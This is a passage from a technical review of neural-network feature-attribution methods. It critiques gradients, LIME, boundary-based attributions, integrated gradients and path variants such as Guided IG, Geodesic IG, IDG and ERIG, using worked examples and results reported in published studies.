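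These experiments changed the model, not the images, so they do not show that unconstrained directions caused the earlier failures, where the model stayed the same, though those directions may well have contributed. Faint noise patterns probably move a photograph off the surface of natural images, into a region where the training data did little to shape the function. Curvature would then describe how the gradient varies there, and the lack of data would explain why training did not prevent that variation. The architecture, initial weights and training procedure influence the unconstrained part of the gradient, so Anders and colleagues go a little too far in calling it essentially random.

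To remedy this, Anders and colleagues project the gradient onto the data surface, which removes the part that points away from it. In the loan example, the honest and the manipulated model then both get 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes. Projected heatmaps of images looked less noisy and were harder to manipulate. However, the surface is difficult to find. For CIFAR-10, they had to train a separate network to estimate it, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and they expect ImageNet to be a challenge.

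Methods that don't use gradients can also depend on model behavior that the predictions don't determine. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a linear model and a random forest on medical data about diabetes. The two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, yet SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by comparing an input with reference data, explained them differently even for an input on which they agreed.

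### Linear surrogates near a curved boundary

LIME, another popular method, looks at a wider area around the input. It samples many variations of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model, called a surrogate, to the results, counting nearby samples more heavily. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. A wide neighborhood averages out the small kinks that make gradients unstable, but it also takes in more of the boundary's large-scale shape.

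Take a model with the score $F = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, whose decision boundary is a circle of radius 1. Suppose neither feature can be negative, as with concentrations in a blood sample. At the input (0.1, 0.9), just inside the circle, the gradient is (−0.2, −1.8). The table shows the best linear fit to samples spread evenly over all permitted values within a given distance of each feature's current value.

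| Distance | Range of $x_1$ | Range of $x_2$ | Weight of $x_1$ | Weight of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.4 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| 1 | 0 to 1.1 | 0 to 1.9 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 0 to 3.1 | 0 to 3.9 | −3.1 | −3.9 |

$x_2$ has nine times the weight of $x_1$ in the smallest neighborhood, but the two weights are almost equal in the largest. Each row accurately summarizes the model over its own neighborhood, but a user who sees only the weights can't tell which neighborhood they describe.

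This shift in direction comes from the combination of a curved boundary and lopsided samples. If negative values were possible, every neighborhood would be centered on the input, and the weights would stay at −0.2 and −1.8. For any model that depends only on the distance from the circle's center, samples spread equally in all directions around the input leave the ratio of the weights unchanged, because the samples on either side of the line through the input and the center balance out.

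A common test case consists of two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) shows that on such data, LIME's fitted boundaries do not match the direction of the nearest part of the model's boundary. In one case the fitted line slopes upwards where the nearby boundary slopes downwards, apparently because the fit follows the boundary's overall shape. *FAT Forensics* (2019), which describes a software toolbox, reports a similar error on the same kind of data. The boundary near the input was almost vertical, but the distribution of the data tilted the linear fit.

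Sampling in a different place is one way to avoid this. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) compares LIME with GSLS, a method that first finds the nearest point of the opposite class and then samples in a small ball around it. GSLS clearly defines the relevant part of the boundary, but one nearby point may not be enough if the boundary surrounds the input on several sides. Bordt and colleagues also note that LIME's results depend on the width of its neighborhood and the number of samples, so a company defending a contested decision could pick the settings that suit it.

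### Using the boundary's own directions

A classification changes at the decision boundary, so a good explanation should arguably describe the boundary near the input. A linear model's gradient does this because it is perpendicular to the boundary everywhere, but a nonlinear model's gradient may not be, because the level set through the input need not be parallel to the boundary. In the earlier example $F = x_1(1 + x_2^2)$, the shortest path from the input (1, 0.5) to the straight boundary runs along $x_1$, but the gradient at that input is (1.25, 1), which is 39 degrees from the $x_1$ axis.

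In a ReLU network, the nearest decision boundary may also lie outside the input's linear piece. The gradient is then perpendicular to the boundary that would exist if that piece went on forever. As evidence that this is common, *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) points out that adversarial attacks usually succeed more often when they recompute the gradient after every small step than when they follow the first gradient all the way.

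Wang and colleagues prove that the mismatch is small if the gradient changes slowly. If it changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the gradient at the input differs from the one at the nearest boundary point by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between them. When the gradient changes quickly, they propose using the boundary directly. They define two boundary attributions:

- The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient of the predicted class's logit at the nearest adversarial example instead of at the input.
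- Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) is ordinary IG with the nearest adversarial example as its baseline.

With more than two classes, the saliency map is not exactly perpendicular to the boundary, because it leaves out the rival class's logit. Finding the exact nearest boundary point is also computationally infeasible for large networks, so Wang and colleagues run several adversarial attacks and keep the result closest to the input.

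The methods were tested on a normally trained ResNet-50, using 1,500 ImageNet photographs with human-drawn boxes around the objects. One of them, SmoothGrad, averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Overlap of positive pixels with the box | Share of total score inside the box | Share of scores in the box that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
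| Gradient at the boundary | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| IG | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 |

Computing the gradient at the boundary instead of at the input made no difference on these measures. BIG did better, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its averaging over several nearby boundary segments. A linear model suggests a less favorable explanation. Let $F = 3x_1 - x_2$, which gives 10 at the input (4, 2). The nearest boundary point is (1, 3), so BIG gives $x_1$ a score of $3 \times 3 = 9$ and $x_2$ a score of $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$. The step from the boundary to the input follows the gradient, so multiplying the two amounts to squaring the weights, which makes every score positive and exaggerates the largest ones. IG with a baseline of zero gives 12 and −2, which shows that $x_2$ counts against the prediction.

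The same squaring should occur approximately in a deep network if its gradient changes little between the boundary and the input. This would explain at least part of the 87 percent of positive scores, and also why BIG's heatmaps look sharper. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the choice of reference point contributes to the high percentage. Comparing heatmaps with the boxes measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, so the results cannot show that BIG describes the network better than IG does.

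Wang and colleagues also found that adversarial training brings the gradient at the input closer to the gradient at the boundary. On ImageNet, the average distance between them fell from 8.48 for the normal network to 0.41 for an adversarially trained one. This distance also shrinks when both gradients get shorter, as they tend to in networks that resist attacks, so the figures don't measure how much more similar the gradients' directions became.

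### Boundary complexity as a warning sign

If an explanation near a complicated boundary can't be made reliable, a program could at least warn the user. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same diagnosis, for whom a jagged boundary makes different features look most important. The paper's method, GPEC, estimates how well the explanation of one input predicts the explanation of another. It finds the boundary points near each input and measures the distances between them along the boundary. A winding boundary makes these distances longer, and the longer they are, the less well one explanation predicts the other. GPEC then uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to turn these estimates into an uncertainty for each explanation.

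Hill and colleagues prove that bending a boundary made of flat pieces always lowers this measure of similarity. But explanations can be stable when the boundary winds and unstable when it is straight, as it is for $x_1(1 + x_2^2)$. For a deterministic explanation method, the uncertainty formula depends only on the inputs and the boundary, not on the explanations. With the same settings, a plain gradient map and an IG map of the same image would therefore get the same uncertainty, even if one changed far more between similar images.

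## How irregular gradients add up along an integration path

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over the straight line from the baseline to the input, so a plateau at the input no longer forces every score to zero. But the average weights all points on the line equally, including those on the plateau. With a single input feature, the plateau adds nothing because a flat output means a zero derivative. With many features, the output can stay flat along the line while individual partial derivatives are large, and IG adds them to the scores.

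### Along the path and off it

Let $v = x - x'$ be the step from the baseline to the input, and let $g$ be the gradient at some point on the line. The gradient splits into a part parallel to $v$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$g = \frac{g^{\top}v}{\|v\|^2}\,v + g^{\perp}$$

Only the parallel part affects how the output changes along the line. The perpendicular part, $g^{\perp}$, is the off-path gradient, which describes how the output would change if the input left the line. IG multiplies each entry of the whole gradient by $v_i$, so both parts enter the score:

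$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{v_i^2}{\|v\|^2}\,\big(F(x)-F(x')\big) + v_i\int_0^1 g_i^{\perp}\,d\alpha$$

Because $g^{\perp}$ is perpendicular to $v$, the off-path terms of all the features add up to zero. Completeness therefore does not limit the size of the individual terms.

The on-path term divides the change in output among the features in proportion to the squared distance each one travels, so it is the same for any model with the same outputs at the two ends of the path. The rest of IG's attribution comes from the off-path gradient. For the earlier linear model $F = 3x_1 - x_2$ at (4, 2), with a baseline of zero, the on-path term gives 8 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. The off-path term adds 4 to $x_1$ and subtracts 4 from $x_2$, which produces the correct contributions of 12 and −2. So the off-path gradient can't be noise in general, but what it adds where the output is flat is disputed.

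The following function has such a stretch:

$$F = \min(1,\,x_1+x_2) + 3\,(x_1-x_2)\,\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$$

The first term is the redundant network from the discussion of saturation, in which either feature alone is enough. The second term is zero until the features sum to more than 1, and above that it adds to the output when $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$. The two features are equal everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the second term stays at zero and the output is flat from the halfway point.

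| Part of the path | Gradient | Change in output | Added to $x_1$ | Added to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second half | $(6\alpha-3,\; 3-6\alpha)$ | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Whole path | | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

In the second half, the gradient grows from zero to (3, −3) and stays perpendicular to the path. In the final scores, $x_1$ appears to contribute more than the whole output and $x_2$ appears to reduce it, although the output stays at 1 if either feature alone returns to zero.

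### Whether the addition is noise

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, argue that any credit from moving along a level set is noise. They split each small step of the path, rather than the gradient, into one part that follows the gradient and accounts for the whole change in output, and another that runs along the level set and leaves the output unchanged. Walker and colleagues turn a similar idea into an axiom, which requires that a point contribute nothing to the attribution if the output is not changing along the path there. IG violates this axiom. In the example, satisfying it would give each feature 0.5.

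The axiom gives the wrong answer for a simple model. Let $F = x_1 - x_2$, with the same baseline and input. The output is zero along the whole line, and IG gives the features 1 and −1. These scores are right, since each feature moved the output by 1 and the two effects offset each other, but the axiom would require two zeros. *IG2* (2024) argues that on a saturated stretch the gradient and the path point in dissimilar directions, so the path is not moving on the important features. Here the gradient and the path are at right angles, but both features are important. Yang and colleagues' argument has the same problem with $3x_1 - x_2$. It would class 3 of the 12 units for $x_1$ as noise, along with −3 units for $x_2$, which leaves the same misleading scores of 9 and 1 as boundary-based IG.

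Gradients can therefore be meaningful even where the output is flat. They are accurate in the two-term function too. At (1, 1), raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, and lowering $x_2$ from 1 to 0.5 raises it to 1.75. Someone who wants to know what the prediction is sensitive to should be told about these effects.

The extra 0.75 is harder to defend as a measure of contribution. For $x_1 - x_2$, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1 and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 1, which matches IG's scores. For the two-term function, neither removal has any effect. The split also depends heavily on the path. Raising $x_1$ to 1 first and then $x_2$ gives scores of 1 and 0, and the opposite order gives 0 and 1, so neither order gives either feature a negative score. I think the extra 0.75 accurately describes how the model behaves just off this particular line, but IG includes it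 in the explanation of how the output rose.

### How much the flat stretch adds in image classifiers

Miglani and colleagues measured the effect with Split IG, a method that divides the path at the first point where the output has completed 90 percent of its rise. Left IG adds up the gradients before that point and Right IG adds up those after it, so the two together equal ordinary IG. By completeness, the Left IG scores sum to 90 percent of the change in output and the Right IG scores to the remaining 10 percent. The researchers explained the logit of the labeled class for 2,500 ImageNet photographs, using 200 steps per path.

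| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the path before the cut | 28% | 38% | 49% |
| Norm of Right IG divided by norm of Left IG | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Cosine similarity, Left and Right | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity, Left and full IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, Right and full IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Area between perturbation curves, Left | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
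| Area between perturbation curves, Right | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Area between perturbation curves, full IG | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Sensitivity, Left | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity, Right | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity, full IG | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

In Inception-v3, the attribution from the last tenth of the rise has a norm about 2.5 times that of the attribution from the first nine tenths. The full heatmap therefore resembles Right IG more than Left IG in all three networks. Moving the cut from 90 to 99 percent of the rise lowers the ratio to 1.57 for Inception-v3, 1.05 for ResNet-50 and 0.76 for VGG-19.

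Length explains much of this. In Inception-v3, the stretch after the cut is about 2.6 times as long as the stretch before it, so the two contribute about equally per unit of length. Miglani and colleagues note that the individual gradients are smaller on the flat stretch. If so, they must cancel each other less there than on the slope, though this comparison can only be rough because it uses averages over many images.

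Measured by the area between perturbation curves, Right IG scores a little over half as much as Left IG. An uninformative ranking would score zero, so the gradients on the flat stretch contain information about what the network uses, not just noise. Including them still makes the ranking worse, since full IG has an area 10 to 14 percent smaller than Left IG. Because the test deletes pixels by setting them to the baseline value, it measures contribution and can't show whether the gradients on the flat stretch correctly describe the network's sensitivities.

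The sensitivity rows show how stable the attributions are. Miglani and colleagues randomly changed each value in the normalized image by up to 0.05 and recorded the largest change in the attribution over ten tries, relative to the attribution's size. Leaving out the plateau, as Left IG does, gives the most stable attributions in every network, but they still change by more than half their size.

How much the plateau adds also depends on whether we explain the logit or the probability. If we explain the probability, the softmax factor $p(1-p)$ nearly removes the plateau's contribution when the probability levels off close to 1, but not when it levels off around 0.5. Probability attributions for two photographs with equally flat output curves may therefore include very different amounts of off-path gradient.

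### Why the off-path gradients fail to cancel

Large off-path gradients would matter little if they pointed in unrelated directions from one point on the path to the next. If a pixel's partial derivative were randomly 1 or −1 at each of 200 points, its average would typically be about 0.07 in magnitude, compared with 1 if the derivative were 1 at every point.

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) examined both the size of the gradients and their agreement. They report that for an example photograph, the slope along the path was close to zero over the last 70 percent of the line, while the norm of the gradient was an order of magnitude larger. They explain that very close to a point on the line, some images have a much higher score and others a much lower one, so the surface beside the line must be steep.

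The size of the gradient alone is unremarkable. A gradient ten times as long as its component along the path, with both measured per unit of distance, is at about 84 degrees to the path. In an image with 150,528 values, a gradient in a random direction would typically be about 390 times as long as that component, even in a linear model.

Kapishnikov and colleagues took the gradients at 10, 50 and 90 percent of the path for a photograph of a house finch and compared each with the gradients at all the other steps. The gradients tended to correlate, so pixels unrelated to the bird could accumulate sizable scores. The two-term function behaves the same way because $x_1$ has a positive derivative throughout the flat half.

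Correlation does not show that the accumulated scores are wrong, though. In a linear model the gradient is the same at every point, so the correlation is perfect, yet IG is exactly right. If the derivative for a pixel keeps its sign over a long stretch of the path, the output may really depend on that pixel in a steady way. Kapishnikov and colleagues call the pixels irrelevant partly because they lie outside the object, which is a judgment about plausibility.

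By contrast, *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) models each gradient as a smooth signal plus random noise that is uncorrelated from point to point, citing the work on shattered gradients. Its experiment adds artificial noise with a variance of 1 to the gradients of three small functions. The resulting variance of IG's scores is about 0.01, which is what averaging over 100 independent points would produce. Averaging over 10,000 points would reduce it to 0.0001, so more computation solves the problem of this kind of noise. The experiment does not test whether real networks have such noise, and the house finch example suggests that at least part of the off-path gradient behaves differently.

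Kapishnikov and colleagues also devised a test that uses closed paths. They start at an image, travel in straight lines through two random points and return to the image. The output is the same at the start and the end, so completeness requires the scores to sum to zero, but individual scores can be nonzero. For the two-term function, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives $x_1$ a score of 1.25 and $x_2$ a score of −0.25. Continuing to (1, 0) adds nothing to either score, and returning to (0, 0) subtracts 1 from the score of $x_1$. The round trip therefore leaves $x_1$ with a score of 0.25 and $x_2$ with −0.25.

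They ran 50 such loops for each of 200 ImageNet photographs. The mean squared score per pixel value was between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 7 × 10⁻⁷ in the three networks they tested. They take the correct score to be zero because they define the correct attribution as the average over all possible paths, and on a closed path every route has a reverse that cancels it. Someone who rejects this definition can still read the result as a measure of how much IG depends on the route, but the loops do not separate that dependence from errors in computing the integral.

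### Errors in computing the integral

Everything so far would remain true if a program could compute the integral exactly. In practice it evaluates the gradient at $m$ points and adds up the results, and a rapidly changing gradient makes this sum inaccurate. Consider

$$f = x_1 + 0.01\,\sin(1000\,x_2)$$

on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The exact attribution to $x_2$ is $0.01\sin(1000)$, or 0.008. Its derivative swings between 10 and −10 about 159 times along the way, and 50 points are far too few to follow it. A right-hand sum, which uses the gradient at the end of each step, gives $x_2$ a score of 0.084. With 200 points the score is −0.039, with 1,000 it is 0.005, and with still more it settles at 0.008. The two-term function responds quite differently to extra points. There, the flat half adds 0.78 to $x_1$ with 50 points and approaches 0.75 as the number grows. Increasing the number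 of points therefore removes numerical error but leaves the off-path contribution in place.

Curvature determines how many points the sum needs. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, give a standard bound. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the error in the total attribution over a straight segment of length $\|\Delta\|$ is at most

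$$\frac{L\,\|\Delta\|^2}{2m}$$

Doubling the number of points $m$ halves the bound. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps at the kinks, so no finite $L$ exists for a line that crosses one. The error still shrinks as $m$ grows, because each jump can affect only the step in which it occurs.

The usual check on the sum is completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding points until the scores sum to within 5 percent of the change in output. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between these two quantities equals the numerical error in the total. But Swain and Singhi (2024) point out in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* that the total can be right while the individual scores are wrong, because positive and negative errors offset each other. The gap is therefore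 only a lower limit on the combined size of the individual errors. With 200 points, the scores in the sine example sum to 0.961 instead of 1.008. This 4.6 percent gap passes the check, although the score of $x_2$ has the wrong sign.

Even the total is often inaccurate at common settings. Swain and Singhi computed IG for about 40,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs in Inception-v3. The average gap was 71 percent with 16 points, 37 percent with 32, 17 percent with 64 and 6.6 percent with 128. The gradient changes fastest at about a tenth of full brightness, where the network begins to recognize the image, and only one or two of 16 evenly spaced points fall in that part of the path. Language models may need more points. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried between 100 and 1,500 and settled on 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models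 and 1,000 for a Qwen model, whose scores converged more slowly.

For ReLU networks, the integral can be computed exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, find every point where the straight integration path crosses from one linear piece into another. The gradient is constant within each piece, so it only needs to be evaluated once per piece. They compared the exact attributions for three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with attributions from ordinary sampling, using enough sample points for the scores to add up approximately, as completeness requires. The sampled attributions were still off by 25, 24 and 45 percent on average, so scores that pass the completeness check can be individually inaccurate.

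The lines crossed many pieces, and exact computation took about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 gradients per image in the three networks. To come within 5 percent of the exact answer, a left-hand sum needed only 137, 150 and 269 points on average, and the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, needed 92, 92 and 223. These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 points. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found cases in which 5 points happened to give an accurate result while 4 or 6 gave a poor one, so they counted a number of points as sufficient only if the error stayed within 5 percent when up to five more were added.

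Attributions depend on the path even when the integral is accurate. Niwarthana and colleagues compared two paths in a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants: the usual straight line and a path through the genotypes of real people in the training data. With 50 points per segment, the completeness gap was about 1 percent on both. On average, the gradient was 2.5 times as large on the straight line, and it varied almost ten times as much from step to step. The two rankings of the variants had a correlation of only 0.41 and shared 38 of their top 100. Some of the disagreement may come from the baselines, because the method that follows real genotypes averages over several baselines. The small completeness gaps don't rule out errors in individual scores, but they make it unlikely that numerical error in the totals explains such different rankings.

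## Changing the integration path or its weights

IG follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but its formula also works for other paths. For any path $\gamma$ from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, the attribution to feature $i$ is

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Scores computed by integrating gradients along a path satisfy completeness for every path, by the chain rule. A different path may avoid regions where large off-path gradients accumulate. Other methods keep the straight line but weight some points more than others, and the resulting scores often violate an axiom.

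### Guided IG: smallest gradients first

Kapishnikov and colleagues wanted the path that minimizes the total size of all the small contributions along the way:

$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int_0^1 \left| \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha} \right| d\alpha$$

Finding it would require the gradient at every possible input, so their method, Guided IG, builds a path greedily:

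1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the features that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10 percent with the smallest absolute partial derivatives.
3. Move only those features towards their values in the input, and add each one's partial derivative times its movement to its score.
4. Compute the gradient at the new point and repeat until every feature has arrived.

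The exact version moves only the feature with the smallest slope, or several if they tie:

$$\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha} = \begin{cases} x_i - x_i' & \text{if } i \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad S = \underset{j:\ \gamma_j \neq x_j}{\arg\min} \left| \frac{\partial F(\gamma)}{\partial x_j} \right|$$

Guided IG is meant to give irrelevant pixels little attribution by changing each feature while its slope is small. But the order in which features change also affects the scores of relevant features. Take $F = \min(1, x_1 + 2x_2)$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. Either feature alone is enough for the full output, and IG gives $x_1$ a score of 1/3 and $x_2$ a score of 2/3. Guided IG changes $x_1$ first because its slope is smaller. The output reaches 1 before $x_2$ has changed, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0, although $x_2$ has the stronger effect.

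Guided IG does not always avoid off-path gradients either. In the two-term function from the discussion of integration paths, the two slopes have the same absolute value everywhere on the diagonal, so Guided IG moves both features together along the straight line and the scores remain 1.25 and −0.25.

The path can also be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the straight line, or 388 times for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, and it may pass through images unlike anything in the training data. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore offer a version that divides the straight line into equal segments and runs Guided IG on each, so the path has to return to the line at the points between segments, called anchors. With many anchors, the result approaches ordinary IG.

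On the closed paths described earlier, where the correct score is taken to be zero, Guided IG had a mean squared error 3.6 to 5.2 times lower than IG's. Guided IG is slower, because each point on the path depends on the gradient at the previous one, so a program cannot process the points as a batch. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, measured about 32 milliseconds per step for Guided IG and 1.6 for IG.

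### Two senses of symmetry

If swapping two features never changes the output, the symmetry axiom requires them to get equal scores whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that guarantees this for every function. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG also preserves symmetry, so a taxonomy that applies the earlier theorem directly will wrongly list it as violating symmetry.

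Both claims are correct. The theorem applies to a fixed path used for all functions, whereas Guided IG computes its path from the function. For the model $x_1 + 2x_2$ at (1, 1), it raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$. Using that path for the symmetric model $x_1x_2$ would give scores of 0 and 1, which violates symmetry. But Guided IG would compute a new path for $x_1x_2$. This model's two slopes are equal whenever the features are equal, so the features move together and each gets a score of one half.

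A small change in the input can break this kind of symmetry. If the input to $x_1x_2$ changes from (1, 1) to (1, 1.01), $x_2$ becomes slightly larger than $x_1$ at the start of the path. The slope with respect to $x_2$ is then smaller, so $x_2$ moves all the way to 1.01 while $x_1$ is still almost zero. With small enough steps, $x_1$ scores about 1.01 and $x_2$ about 0. At (1.01, 1), these scores are swapped. IG gives each feature 0.505 in both cases. A method designed to remove noise can therefore be less stable than IG, because a tiny change in the input can reverse the order in which features move.

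Choosing a path for each model also violates linearity, the axiom that the scores for a sum of two models must equal the sum of their separate scores. At (1, 2), Guided IG gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 2 and 0 for the model $x_1x_2$, and 0 and 10 for $5x_2$. For the sum of the two models, it gives 0 and 12 rather than the 2 and 10 that linearity requires.

### Geodesic IG: paths of least resistance

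Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, choose the whole path at once. Their method, Geodesic IG, treats a steep gradient as resistance and looks for the path with the lowest total. In the form that they compute, the length of a path is

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \|\nabla F(\gamma(t))\|\,\|\dot\gamma(t)\|\,dt$$

where $\dot\gamma$ is the velocity along the path. A geodesic is a shortest path under such a measure of length. Geodesic IG puts this path into the general formula for $A_i$.

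For models with few input features, Salek and Enguehard sample thousands of points, connect each to its nearest neighbors, and give every connection a length based on the gradients along it. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route from the baseline to the input. Images have too many features for this method, so an optimizer instead bends the straight line away from steep regions, while a penalty limits how far it moves. The printed formula subtracts the gradient term from a quantity to be minimized, which would draw the path toward steep regions. This is presumably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite.

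Their theoretical case rests on a new axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness, which requires the absolute scores to add up to the absolute change in output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} |A_i| = |F(x) - F(x')|$$

Salek and Enguehard state that a path satisfies this axiom if and only if it is a geodesic. The linear model $F = x_1 - x_2$ is a counterexample. From (0, 0) to (2, 1), every path gives scores of 2 and −1, because the gradient is the same everywhere. The absolute scores add up to 3, but the axiom requires them to add up to the output change of 1, so no path satisfies it. Their proof assumes that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient, but a path that does so from (0, 0) never reaches (2, 1). The axiom is also undesirable here, since a method that satisfies it cannot report that one feature raised the output and another lowered it.

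The theorem uses a slightly different length from the one above. The length above counts only the change in output along the path, so every path on which the output rises steadily is equally short, and the geodesic is not unique. Uniqueness also matters for symmetry. If a steep region lies between the baseline and the input of a symmetric model, two mirror-image detours may be equally short, and following either one gives the two features different scores.

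Salek and Enguehard tested the image version on 100 photographs with ConvNeXt, an image classifier. They masked the highest-scoring pixels and measured the average fall in the predicted probability, which was 0.27 for Geodesic IG, 0.21 for IG, 0.20 for Guided IG and 0.16 for a random ranking. They give no confidence intervals. Geodesic IG took about 14 minutes per image, and IG took about one second.

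Geodesic IG was also tested on the two half-moons of points. For each method, the test ranked the points by the sum of their absolute scores and counted how many in the top half the model had assigned to class 1. Geodesic IG did best when results were averaged over noise levels. But the test assumes much of what it is meant to support, because a method that satisfies the new axiom has absolute scores that add up to the rise in output, and so will pass almost automatically.

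Other methods aim for realistic intermediate images. Blur IG starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Manifold Integrated Gradients uses a generative model to keep the path close to realistic images, which requires training that model and retraining the classifier on its reconstructions. IG2 instead builds both the baseline and the path through repeated gradient updates towards a counterfactual input.

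### Counting some points more than others

Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG), from Walker and colleagues, keeps the straight line and multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output along it:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Points where the output is flat contribute nothing, so IDG satisfies the axiom for paths that Walker and colleagues added. If the output rises steadily, IDG averages the gradient over equal steps in output, while IG averages it over equal steps in distance.

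IDG does not satisfy completeness even when the output never falls, contrary to what Walker and colleagues claim. Its scores add up to the integral of $(dF/d\alpha)^2$, so doubling a model's output quadruples them. Where the output falls along the path, the extra factor $dF/d\alpha$ is negative, so features that lower the output get positive credit.

Most of the path contributes little to IDG, so evenly spaced points waste computation. Walker and colleagues first evaluate the output at 50 points and then place another 50 where it rises fastest. In one example, 31 of the second 50 fell in the first fifth of the path. They report that 50 points placed this way gave heatmaps as good as 600 evenly spaced ones.

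On ResNet-101, IDG had a deletion score of 0.108, compared with 0.181 for IG (lower is better). Left IG, which cuts the path after 90 percent of the rise, scored 0.148. Leaving out the plateau therefore gave a little under half of IDG's improvement over IG, without any new weighting.

Path-Sampled IG, from Kamalov and colleagues, averages IG over many baselines chosen at random on the line between the original baseline and the input. A gradient at position $\alpha$ counts only for the baselines that lie before it. If the baselines are spread evenly, this is a fraction $\alpha$ of them, so the average reduces to a single integral:

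$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The method uses no random sampling and takes no more computation than IG. Kamalov and colleagues prove that it reduces the variance caused by gradient noise to one third, provided the noise at different points is unrelated.

But the weights also shrink the signal. If the true gradient is constant, the score halves while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 0.58 of its former value, so the noise grows by about 15 percent relative to the score. Halving every IG score would reduce the variance to one quarter, a larger reduction than Path-Sampled IG achieves, without improving the heatmap.

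The assumption of unrelated noise also conflicts with the correlated gradients that Kapishnikov and colleagues found. Path-Sampled IG brings back part of the saturation problem that IG was meant to solve, because it gives more weight to the flat end of the path. In Inception-v3, where Miglani and colleagues' cut came 28 percent of the way along the path on average, Path-Sampled IG gives the part before the cut an average weight of 0.14 and the flat part after it 0.64. For the saturating function $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, the score falls from 0.993 with IG to 0.192 with Path-Sampled IG.

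### Dividing each rise in output among the features

IDGI and ERIG leave the distance a feature travels out of the formula. They take the change in output over each small step of the line and divide it among the features:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_i\big(\nabla F(x^{(k)})\big)\,\Big(F(x^{(k)}) - F(x^{(k-1)})\Big), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

The weights sum to 1 at every step, so completeness holds exactly, even with few steps. In IDGI, the method of Yang and colleagues, a feature's weight is its share of the squared gradient, where $g_i$ is the partial derivative for feature $i$:

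$$w_i = \frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}$$

Myana and colleagues replace this share with a softmax in Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG):

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

The formula gives the most even weights that still put some minimum emphasis on features with large gradients. Raising the temperature $\tau$ spreads the credit more evenly, from nearly all of it on a few features to almost equal shares for every feature.

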